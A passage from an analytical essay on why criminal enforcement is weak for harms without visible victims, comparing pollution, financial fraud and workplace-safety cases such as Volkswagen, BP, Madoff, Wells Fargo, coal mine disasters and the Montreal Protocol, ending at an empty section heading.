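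Criminal enforcement in Europe was weak for most of the period in which deaths from fine particles fell by 57%. The European Environment Agency attributes the fall to limits on air quality and national emissions, and reports that sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 85.7%. Regulators do not need many prosecutions to enforce limits that a power station can meet by fitting a filter or giving up coal. A policy can therefore be fairly successful with little punishment, at least where the polluters are large, stationary and few.

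### Cleaner air on the days that count

Many polluters respond to the risk of detection, as the economist Eric Zou showed in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). The EPA decides whether a county meets the limits for particles from samples taken at ground-level sites. To save money, hundreds of these sites take a sample only every sixth day, on a calendar the agency publishes in advance. Zou used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air around these sites on all six days of the cycle.

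Satellite data showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap did not appear around sites that took samples every day, and it disappeared when a monitor closed. In counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, the gap was more than 7%. Only the monitoring schedule follows a six-day cycle, so deliberate action is by far the most likely cause. Zou doesn't blame factories alone. A county that exceeds the limit can lose federal highway money, and cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less when a monitor was running.

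Daily monitoring at the sites on the six-day schedule would have cost about $12 million a year. American regulators would spend roughly that much to prevent one or two deaths, so leaving the monitors off probably wasn't worth the savings. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China introduced automatic monitors, local officials took more action against firms and pollution fell.

Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that inspections and penalties reduce emissions as well as recorded violations. *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises their argument that firms regulators have already targeted are substantially less likely to break the rules again. Fines also deter other firms in the area. In a 2005 study of paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional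 fine cut violations across the whole state by about two thirds in the following year. They could not detect any effect from sanctions without a fine, which suggests that the EPA's recent preference for orders that cost offenders little may weaken deterrence.

These studies mostly cover large American plants that regulators already know about, and their findings may not apply to someone who secretly dumps solvent. But they are evidence against the idea that polluters ignore the law because their victims are invisible, since a modest fine changes polluters' behaviour without making the victims more visible.

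### Eleven named dead and 59 modelled ones

On 20 April 2010 an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days. BP pleaded guilty to fourteen crimes, including eleven counts of manslaughter, and agreed to pay $4 billion. It later paid a civil penalty of $5.5 billion for the spill.

Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In 2015 Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the country. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. Its criminal and civil penalties came to $4.3 billion, but no prosecutor charged anyone with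 causing the deaths.

Comparing BP with Volkswagen is close to the best test of the casualty explanation, which predicts that Volkswagen should have been treated more leniently. The charges fit this prediction, but the punishments mostly do not. BP's criminal fine was $1.256 billion, of which only $5.5 million was for the eleven manslaughter counts, at $500,000 each. Nearly all of the rest was for the polluted water and the dead birds.

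No one went to prison for the deaths either. Prosecutors charged two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but a judge threw out half of the counts and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. One supervisor received probation for a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other. By contrast, US courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to 40 months and seven years in prison, and in 2025 a German court sentenced two more to prison.

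The most likely reason is intent. The supervisors misread a pressure test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers designed a deception and then lied about it to regulators. Fraud charges also let prosecutors punish the company without proving that its exhaust had killed any particular person. Price would probably call this grafting, since it attached a new kind of pollution offence to an old norm against cheating. The method still works, as it did in March 2025, when a court imposed a criminal fine of $521 million on the truck maker Hino for falsifying emissions data for years and ordered it to forfeit another $1 billion.

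### Knowing endangerment

American pollution law treats danger to particular people as a separate, more serious crime. Someone who knowingly breaks the Clean Air Act usually faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to fifteen years if they release a hazardous pollutant knowing that it puts another person in "imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Clean Water Act raises its maximum from three years to fifteen in the same way, and the law on hazardous waste has a similar offence. Courts can convict people of these "knowing endangerment" offences even if nobody dies.

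The word "imminent" excludes most statistical deaths. If a factory's illegal emissions raise the yearly risk of death by 1 in 2,000 for each of 100,000 residents, about 50 of them will die each year. None of them is in imminent danger, so the manager probably faces five years at most. A foreman who sends one worker into a tank of fumes with a 50% chance of survival faces fifteen years, though the expected number of deaths is only one half.

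Actual sentences differ at least as much. In 1996 Allen Elias, who owned a fertiliser company in Idaho, sent workers without protective equipment to clean a tank that contained cyanide. One of them, Scott Dominguez, aged 20, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. A judge sentenced Elias to seventeen years in prison. According to the EPA, J.H. Baxter, an Oregon wood treatment company, knowingly vented hazardous pollutants into the air for years, and its president was sentenced to 90 days in prison in 2025.

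This is the best support for the casualty explanation in the field, because both men were easy to trace and had lied to the authorities. A defender of proportionality could reply that sending a man you know into a poisoned tank is worse than exposing thousands of strangers to a small risk, and many people would agree. But the reply is weaker if the small risks add up to 50 deaths a year, more than the foreman could ever have caused.

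### Budgets, politics and industry

New pollution enforcement lawsuits in the United States fell by 87% between 2013 and 2025. A lack of visible victims cannot explain the fall, because pollution's victims were no more visible in 2013. Inside Climate News traces the start of the decline to 2010, when Republicans won control of the House of Representatives and began to target the Environmental Protection Agency's budget, and it continued under Biden. By the end of June 2026, the agency had lost more than a quarter of the staff it had when Trump returned to office. WTJX (2026) reports that at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division have also left.

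Politics evidently affects which cases go forward. Laura Thoms, a former senior lawyer in that division, told Inside Climate News that its political head now has to approve every case. In March 2025 the department dropped a lawsuit against Denka, whose plant in Louisiana had exposed its neighbours to a likely carcinogen, and the company later settled with the EPA for a fine of just under $1 million. The agency also withdrew a complaint against the GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres, over a disinfectant that can burn skin. That complaint could have led to a penalty of more than $4 million. The withdrawal looks bad because the company was a major donor to Trump's campaign, but nobody has published evidence that the donation was the reason.

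The administration argues that orders to comply bring polluters into line sooner than long negotiations over penalties. This is plausible for a town that is late with its list of lead pipes, but less so for a refinery that saves money every day it delays. The argument also conflicts with the evidence on fines and paper mills.

Corporate power does not easily explain the largest penalties, which fell on some of the world's biggest companies. BP, Volkswagen and Hino may have had less influence in Congress because they are foreign, but Cummins, an American engine maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion for cheating on emissions. Industry seems to have more influence over how many cases the government brings than over the outcome of a case as blatant as Volkswagen's.

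Penalties in ordinary civil cases do not follow injuries closely either. In 2025 Clearwater Paper paid $440,393 over safety failings connected with a chlorine leak that led workers to seek medical attention. The same year, Costco paid $3.1 million, mainly for importing gloves with unapproved claims about killing germs. The EPA chose both cases as highlights, so they may not be typical, but a regulator concerned mainly with visible victims would not have set the two penalties this way.

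The invisibility of pollution's victims probably matters most because it lets politicians cut enforcement with little risk of blame. If a government stopped inspecting aircraft and one crashed, voters would know whom to blame, but if it stopped inspecting refineries, the extra deaths would appear years later as a slightly higher rate of heart disease. This fits Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics, since the many people who benefit from a rule hardly notice when it weakens. Governments can still act without visible victims, as they did when they agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer before anyone could identify a person killed by its loss. Comparing pollution with mine safety over the same years would be a fair test of the casualty explanation, because the victims of mining deaths can be identified. If mine inspections survived the same budget cuts much better than refinery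 inspections, that would support the explanation more strongly than the American figures alone can.

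## Financial fraud: enforcement records for losses of money

Most pollution cases in the United States never reach a criminal court, and the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland found the same for business offences in general. For *White Collar Crime* (1949), he collected the decisions that courts and government commissions had made against 70 of the country's largest corporations over their histories, about 45 years on average. The offences included financial fraud, false advertising, price fixing and unfair labour practices. *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) reports that Sutherland counted 980 decisions, an average of 14 per corporation, and that only 158 (16%) came from criminal courts.

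Sutherland still thought most such decisions were findings of crime. In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (1945), he argued that an act is a crime if the law describes it as socially injurious and provides a penalty, whichever body decides the case. Paul Tappan, a lawyer and sociologist, replied in 1947 that nobody is a criminal until a criminal court has convicted him under its stricter rules of proof and intent. Tappan's objection weakens Sutherland's most striking figure, that 97.1% of the corporations were repeat offenders, because a corporation needed only two adverse decisions of any kind in several decades to be counted as one. It doesn't affect Sutherland's finding that the authorities rarely took large companies to criminal courts.

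His explanation did not mention bloodshed. He argued that companies escaped the stigma of a criminal trial because the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which made price fixing a crime, also let the government ask for an injunction, and Congress copied the idea in later laws. He also thought corporations chose victims who could not fight back. He quoted the financier Daniel Drew, who regretted taking money from the powerful Cornelius Vanderbilt when he could have taken the same sum from losers "scattered all over the country". The memoir he quoted is probably largely invented, but the reasoning anticipates Olson's.

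Sutherland called embezzlement one of the most foolish white-collar crimes because the embezzler steals from a strong organisation. The banker J. W. Harriman was convicted of embezzlement in the 1930s, but nobody brought criminal charges against the banks that had helped to conceal it. The power explanation predicts this kind of difference in treatment.

Another of Sutherland's points refines the tracing explanation. A burglary is obvious but the burglar is unknown, whereas a company's managers are known, so they have to hide that an offence took place at all.

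Simpson and her colleagues later examined 10,812 federal cases against large listed companies from 1996 to 2014. Fewer than 5% were criminal, but the share was 16.6% for accounting fraud and bribery and only 0.5% for environmental and anti-competitive offences. If casualties decided which cases became criminal, pollution cases should have been criminal more often than accounting fraud cases. The gap may partly exist because many pollution cases are minor permit breaches, while false accounts are themselves some evidence of intent.

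### Prosecutors and police

American prosecutors bring far fewer fraud cases than they used to. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, counts white-collar prosecutions from Justice Department records. They peaked at over 10,000 in the 2011 fiscal year, and convictions halved from 8,567 that year to 4,292 in 2024, according to Punjab Outlook's *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024*. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) reports 2,008 prosecutions in the six months to March 2026. At that rate, the total for the year would be a little over 4,000, half as many as 20 years ago.

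TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026) lists 428 new prosecutions that month. Fraud on health care, federal programmes or financial institutions made up 49% of them, consumer fraud 4.2% (about 18 cases) and securities fraud 3% (about 13 cases). Governments and banks employ auditors and investigators who can hand prosecutors a nearly finished case, but defrauded consumers generally have no such staff.

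In England and Wales, fraud accounted for 4.5 million (46%) of the 9.7 million crimes in the main survey's headline count for the year to June 2026 (Office for National Statistics, 2026). That count leaves out sexual offences and crimes against businesses. In 2025, police forces had 1,970 full-time staff working on economic crime, 0.8% of the workforce and the same share as in 2021, according to *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026). The following year, forces added 3,814 people to neighbourhood policing, almost twice the number working on economic crime, according to *Police workforce, England and Wales* (Home Office, 2026).

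Staff numbers alone do not prove neglect, because a murder inquiry takes more work than a stolen card number and banks refund many fraud victims. According to *A 'victimless crime'?* (Skidmore, 2025), a report for the Police Foundation think tank, about 70% of frauds have some international element, but this cannot fully explain why so few cases lead to a charge. Police recorded 1.3 million frauds in 2024, and 3,641 cases led to a charge in the latest year, according to the report. Even if 30% of the recorded frauds, or 390,000, were purely domestic and every charge came from this group, the charge rate for domestic fraud would be only 0.9%, compared with 10.5% for robbery.

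Only 3.5% of reported frauds count as suitable for investigation. The police pass cases on according to how likely an investigation is to succeed, and they have no common way of judging how badly the victim suffered. This fits the tracing explanation. But Skidmore also found that local forces rarely give fraud priority over violent and sexual crimes, as the casualty explanation predicts. Most people would probably want the police to make that choice, though, when they can't investigate everything.

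### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

Prosecution counts leave out fraud that never comes to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated its extent from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. One client was the energy company Enron, whose fraud emerged in late 2001 and ruined Andersen's reputation. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search their books for fraud. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also had strong reason to investigate these companies.

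Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the unexpected scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If so,

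share of frauds detected in normal times = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate at former Andersen clients)

Auditors helped expose 7 frauds among the former clients (1.98%) and 14 among the rest (0.58%). The ratio of these rates, 0.58 / 1.98, implies that only 29% of such frauds come to light in normal times. Combining this measure with one based on companies that had to correct their published accounts gives a best estimate of 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, so the true proportion was about 3.4% / 0.33 ≈ 10%.

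The real detection rate is lower than 33% if some frauds at the former clients stayed hidden, and higher if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of greater dishonesty in eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000. From 2004 to 2006, once the scrutiny had faded, the former clients no longer had significantly more exposed fraud than other companies.

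I worry more that the new auditors may have insisted on corrections that a calmer accountant would have considered debatable. The paper acknowledges that all of its frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict. Even its highest estimate of the detection rate implies that more than half of corporate frauds go undetected.

If a company gains $10 million from fraud that has a one-in-three chance of being exposed, the penalty must be $30 million to cancel out the gain on average, and higher if the company might escape punishment after exposure. A false balance sheet causes no visible accident, such as a derailment, so it can go unnoticed until the money runs out.

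### Prison terms that rise with the loss

When prosecutors do win a fraud conviction, American law treats the loss of money as very serious. Federal judges consult guidelines that give each offence a level and convert the level into a range of months in prison. For fraud, the level depends mainly on the amount lost. These are the ranges for a first offender under the loss table that the US Sentencing Commission set in 2015, before other adjustments, with two kinds of killing for comparison:

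| Offence | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|
| Fraud, $5,000 lost | 0–6 months |
| Fraud, $300,000 lost | 30–37 months |
| Fraud, $10 million lost | 70–87 months |
| Fraud, $600 million lost | 210–262 months |
| Killing someone through recklessness | 27–33 months |
| Second-degree murder | 235–293 months |

A $10 million fraud therefore carries a recommended sentence more than twice as long as the one for recklessly killing someone, and the recommended sentences for the largest frauds come close to those for murder. This is hard to reconcile with the casualty explanation. The table also adds losses together, so taking $10 from each of a million people counts the same as taking $10 million from one person, which avoids the mistake Parfit warned about. Judges have been free to depart from the guidelines since 2005 and often give shorter sentences for the biggest frauds, but a long term remains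 a real possibility.

In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, some of whom had received wrong results. A judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. Holmes had pitched to investors herself and had little contact with patients, so the verdict probably reflects her direct role in the investors' losses more than any preference for the rich.

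### Madoff, the 2008 crisis and Wells Fargo

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, spent decades paying existing investors with money from new ones. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist, and the clients lost well over $15 billion of the money they had paid in. In June 2009 Judge Denny Chin sentenced him to 150 years in prison, the maximum. Chin had heard from people who lost their life savings, and he called the fraud "not merely a bloodless financial crime that takes place just on paper". His response is close to what Schein and Gray's theory predicts.

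The authorities did much worse before Madoff's arrest. A financial analyst, Harry Markopolos, had been warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, since 2000. The scheme ended only when the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than Madoff had, and he confessed to his sons, who turned him in.

The crisis itself did far more damage, and the banks that had sold bad mortgage securities agreed to large settlements, including $13 billion from JPMorgan in 2013 and $16.65 billion from Bank of America in 2014. But people often name Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who received 30 months for hiding losses on mortgage bonds, as the only Wall Street executive to go to prison over the crisis. In 2009 a jury acquitted two managers of Bear Stearns hedge funds, although their emails had expressed doubts about investments they were promoting. Woll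 (2021) points out that prosecutors have to connect misconduct inside a company to particular people, and that judges have made this harder by narrowing the relevant laws. But Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, argued in 2014 that prosecutors could have relied on executives' wilful blindness, and that they had got out of the habit of building cases against individuals.

In 2011 a judge sentenced Lee Farkas to 30 years in prison, a punishment as severe as many street criminals receive. Farkas ran the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, which sold worthless or non-existent loans to Colonial Bank. Several of his colleagues testified against him.

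Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' consent between 2002 and 2016, sometimes by forging signatures. The bank's first review found only about $2.6 million in wrongful fees, and the average refund was about $25. The company paid $185 million in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020, more than a thousand times those fees. It also dismissed some 5,300 employees, most of them junior. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

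Provable intent seems to best explain the difference between these cases. Madoff confessed and Farkas's colleagues gave evidence, whereas a banker who sold bad mortgages in 2007 could say that he had believed in them, as everyone else had. But intent was not enough at Wells Fargo, where employees forged signatures and prosecutors charged hardly any of them. No customer had lost enough to press for a trial. Many victims of the mortgage crisis had lost a great deal, including pension funds and insurers that could afford good lawyers, and they recovered some of it in civil courts, which do not require proof of a crime. A long prison sentence seems to require both a lie that prosecutors can prove and victims who each lost a lot, although this is based on a few famous cases, not a sample.

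The offender's status fits less well, since Madoff was much more eminent than Farkas and received a longer sentence. But his reputation probably helped him while he was a suspect, because the SEC's examiners repeatedly accepted his explanations without checking whether his trades had taken place. High status may affect whether an investigation begins more than it affects the outcome of a trial.

### Agreements instead of convictions

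Since the 1990s, American prosecutors have dealt with many large companies through deferred prosecution agreements. The prosecutor files charges but promises to drop them after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. Wells Fargo's $3 billion settlement included such an agreement. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charges.

The usual defence of these agreements is that they can bring in a large fine and force changes in management without destroying innocent people's jobs. It starts with the case of Arthur Andersen, which prosecutors charged with obstructing justice in 2002. The firm's conviction finished off a business that had employed about 28,000 Americans, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

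Critics reply that the threat loses its force if prosecutors never carry it out. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 535 such agreements between 1992 and mid-2019. Repeat offenders signed 78 of them. There were 38 of these offenders, and 36 of those companies were among the world's largest listed companies. Prosecutors offered similar arrangements to fewer than 1% of individuals in 2018. The pattern resembles the one Sutherland described, since an agreement, like an injunction, lets a company avoid the stigma of a conviction.

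Prosecutors also make agreements with companies in cases involving many deaths. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, which had approved the plane without full information about its flight control software. In 2021 they deferred the prosecution in exchange for $2.5 billion. They later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but in 2025 they settled for a non-prosecution agreement despite objections from many of the victims' families. Under the casualty explanation, we would expect a harsher outcome for Boeing than for Wells Fargo. The power explanation fits this case better because Boeing is a major defence contractor.

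Power protects some large companies more than others. Woll found that foreign firms are more likely than American ones to pay a fine, and that their fines are on average 6.6 times as large. American prosecutors may pursue only the worst foreign cases, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is consistent with the heavy penalties for BP, Volkswagen and Hino.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

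American white-collar prosecutions fell by 10% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, while the Trump administration moved resources to immigration, border protection and drugs (Tomaso, 2026, *Texas' top 10 white-collar crime cases of 2025*). In 2025, fines related to money laundering dropped by 54% and investigations of tax schemes by 63% (Bantz, 2026, *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*). Immigration offences mostly don't injure anyone either, so the administration evidently does treat offences without casualties as urgent when it considers them a political priority.

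The federal government has also given more priority to frauds in which it is the victim. In May 2025 the Justice Department's criminal division put fraud against health care and other federal programmes at the top of its list of white-collar priorities and added tariff evasion. In January 2026 the White House announced a new fraud division after scandals over publicly funded programmes in Minnesota. By contrast, President Trump suspended enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials for several months in 2025, and the department resumed it under narrower rules.

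Trump also pardoned or released people convicted of defrauding investors. In March 2025 he pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, who had been sentenced to four years in prison. Prosecutors had wanted Milton to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. In November Trump commuted the seven-year sentence of David Gentile, a fund manager convicted of defrauding thousands of small investors, less than two weeks after Gentile reported to prison. Pardoning someone who had killed those investors would surely have caused a much bigger scandal, so the absence of casualties probably lowers the political risk of pardons, as it does for cuts in pollution enforcement.

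Not all federal prosecutors attribute the slowdown in white-collar cases to a change in priorities. Bloomberg Law's *US Prosecutor in NY Says 2025 Was 'Reset' for White-Collar Crime* (2025) quotes Alixandra Smith, who led the criminal division of the federal prosecutor's office in Brooklyn. She blamed the slower year on a hiring freeze and a government shutdown, and said her office had since hired new people and still gave priority to white-collar crime. Staffing matters, but national white-collar prosecutions had not recovered by June 2026, when TRAC put them 18% below their level a year earlier.

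## When deaths change the rules, and when rules come without deaths

People in mining and aviation often say that safety rules are written in blood, meaning that governments act only after somebody dies. This applies the casualty explanation to how rules are made instead of how they are enforced. If it is right, deaths should regularly lead to strict rules, and strict rules should rarely appear without deaths.

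### A storm and a school shooting

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a teenager near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, and relief followed.

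Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether the contrast was a coincidence, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. A worse disaster attracts both reporters and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not isolate the effect of coverage. They instead used the Olympic Games, which affect coverage but have nothing to do with need. They also measured "news pressure", the minutes an evening broadcast spent on its top three stories.

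The US government sent relief to 19% of the disasters. During the Olympics the chance was about 5 percentage points lower, and a disaster needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance as on an ordinary day. News pressure had a similar effect. The chance of relief rose by 0.0442 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of deaths, and fell by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. Pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes, so a disaster in the busiest period needed

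exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

times as many deaths as one in the quietest.

News coverage made little difference to whether most disasters received relief. On average it raised the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points, since the worst earthquakes get help anyway and many small floods never do. For borderline disasters, which the networks covered only on slow news days, it raised the chance by about 70 points, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

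Journalists responded more to deaths than to other suffering. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, but a tenfold increase in injured, homeless or needy people raised it by only three. Relief officials gave deaths and other suffering about equal weight. This supports the casualty explanation, at least for the press.

The kind of death mattered even more. Other things equal, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people to get as much coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. Famine victims have names and faces too, so a lack of visible casualties does not explain the difference. Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID, wrote that famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on", which is close to Nixon's point about slow violence.

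But sending relief is much easier than making a rule. In those years, a declaration let an ambassador initially spend up to $25,000, while a safety rule can cost an industry money for decades.

### Five coal mine disasters

American mining laws fit the saying about blood well. Congress passed one in 1952 after an explosion killed more than 100 miners, another in 1969 after an explosion killed 78, and another in 1977, five years after a fire killed 91. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines how nearby mines behave after a disaster. From 2000 to 2014, five accidents in American underground coal mines each killed at least five people. The researchers excluded those five mines and compared other mines in the same states, before and after each disaster, with mines elsewhere.

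In the second year after a disaster, minor accidents at neighbouring mines were 18% lower and coal output per hour of work was 11% lower. The rate of deaths fell by 80%, but the researchers advise caution about this figure because deaths had also been unusually low in three of the eight quarters before the disasters. Coal companies in the affected states also employed more managers. Inspectors did not visit the neighbouring mines more often, so the companies seem to have changed their behaviour for other reasons, perhaps because they expected harsher treatment if they had an accident too. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no long-run effect on accidents, though productivity seems to have stayed lower.

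The five disasters killed 68 of the 295 miners who died in those years. The other 227 died in ones, twos or threes, and their deaths changed much less. Inspectors visited a mine 31% more often in the year after a death there, and minor accidents fell by 14% in the second year, but the rates of severe accidents and deaths did not measurably change. The two groups of victims were equally identifiable and worked in the same industry under the same law, but differed in how many died at once.

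A response to deaths can also be too strong. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the extra safety after a mine disaster at $1.93 per hour of work, assuming a life is worth $6.5 million. They valued the lost output at $4.84 per hour, two and a half times as much.

Fines can change behaviour without another disaster. A 2006 mining law introduced penalties of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries fell by 20% after a mine received such a penalty, about as much as minor accidents fell after a nearby disaster, while productivity fell by only 6%. But Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed twelve miners.

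### Events that focus attention

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time. It must also do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, so a near miss can qualify.

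Birkland found that an event has more effect on policy when organised people are ready to use it. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. Hurricanes did great damage, but they had no comparable group and led to much less policy debate.

The oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 killed no one directly. But television showed oil-soaked birds and otters, environmental groups had proposals ready, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, ending more than a decade of deadlock. Because people could see the animals suffering, the spill counts more against a theory about human deaths than against Schein and Gray's theory about suffering.

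Deaths, attention and organised supporters are not always enough to change the rules. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers received 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the US Senate. Organised gun owners opposed it, and senators from rural states had more to fear from them than from the larger number of voters who mildly approved of the checks.

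### Deaths on the road and at work

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, and within days the aviation regulator restricted helicopter flights near the airport. Road crashes killed about 39,000 people in the United States in 2024, or roughly 107 a day, without prompting any comparable response.

Crashes had killed around 30,000 Americans or more in most years since 1930, but Congress did not require safety standards for new cars until 1966. The public already knew about the deaths, but Ralph Nader had recently published a book blaming car designers, and then it came out that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him. The scandal gave the public someone to blame. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by more than three quarters, partly because of the standards.

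Rules that annoy drivers have fared worse. New cars for 1974 would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers complained, and Congress abolished the requirement in a year when about 45,000 people died on the roads. The rule cost little money because the belts were already in the cars. But it inconvenienced most voters, whereas a standard for steering columns burdens a few manufacturers.

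Workplace deaths are harder for the casualty explanation to account for, because the victim is known and the employer is easy to find. OSHA's *Section 17*, the agency's copy of the penalties in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, lists a maximum of six months in prison for a first offence when an employer's wilful violation of a safety rule kills a worker. TRAC's *Civil and criminal penalties* lists the same maximum for tipping off an employer about an inspection.

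Work injuries killed 5,070 people in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports that prosecutors have brought only 144 criminal cases over worker deaths in the history of the 1970 workplace safety law, or two to three a year, and that the median federal penalty for a death is $16,550. Most deaths do not involve a wilful violation, so prosecutions should be far fewer than deaths, but the EPA opened 199 criminal cases in 2023 alone, according to ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S*. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, says the Trump administration has referred no cases for prosecution under the 1970 law, Common Dreams reports.

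Allen Elias sent a worker into a tank containing cyanide and was sentenced to seventeen years in prison under pollution law. The worker survived with brain damage, so the workplace law's penalty for fatal violations did not apply.

The power explanation accounts for a six-month maximum better than tracing or proportionality, neither of which explains it. Employers know what stricter rules would cost them, but the workers who will die next year don't know it will be them, so they have no special reason to lobby. *Protecting America's Workers Act* (Senate HELP Committee, 2026) describes a bill that would allow felony charges when a knowing violation kills or seriously injures someone. Democrats have proposed similar bills since the 2000s, and none has passed.

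Mines get far more supervision than other workplaces. The law requires four inspections of every underground mine each year, while there is one workplace safety inspector for every 93,877 workers. This may be partly because accidents sometimes kill dozens of miners at once, but miners also had a powerful union when Congress wrote the law. Even in mining, the current administration has indefinitely stopped enforcing a limit on silica dust, which destroys the lungs over many years.

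### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. Every country has since joined the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

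When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody could name a person killed by ozone loss, and scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. American officials had forecast many deaths from skin cancer, so deaths mattered to the decision, but only as statistics. According to the casualty explanation, such forecasts should have persuaded almost no one.

Industry had fairly little to lose. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only a small part of its revenue from them. It could develop substitutes and sell them at a higher price once governments restricted CFCs. American producers also feared that Congress would regulate them but not their European rivals, so in 1986 they supported an international limit. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay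 for the switch.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes let part of a reactor core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and the average person living nearby received less radiation than from a chest X-ray. Yet in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the accident was the main story on the day with the highest news pressure of 1979, ahead of any day of the Iran hostage crisis that year.

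Government regulators tightened their rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. Nuclear companies went further and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year. The institute sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and grades what they find. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other companies, which embarrasses the worst performers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

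Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competitors would submit to this. A second accident at any plant could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved. The system did not always work. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but its pressure helped to remove the company's top managers only after the shutdown. American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity around 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s, partly because they have fewer unplanned shutdowns.

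### Breach notification laws

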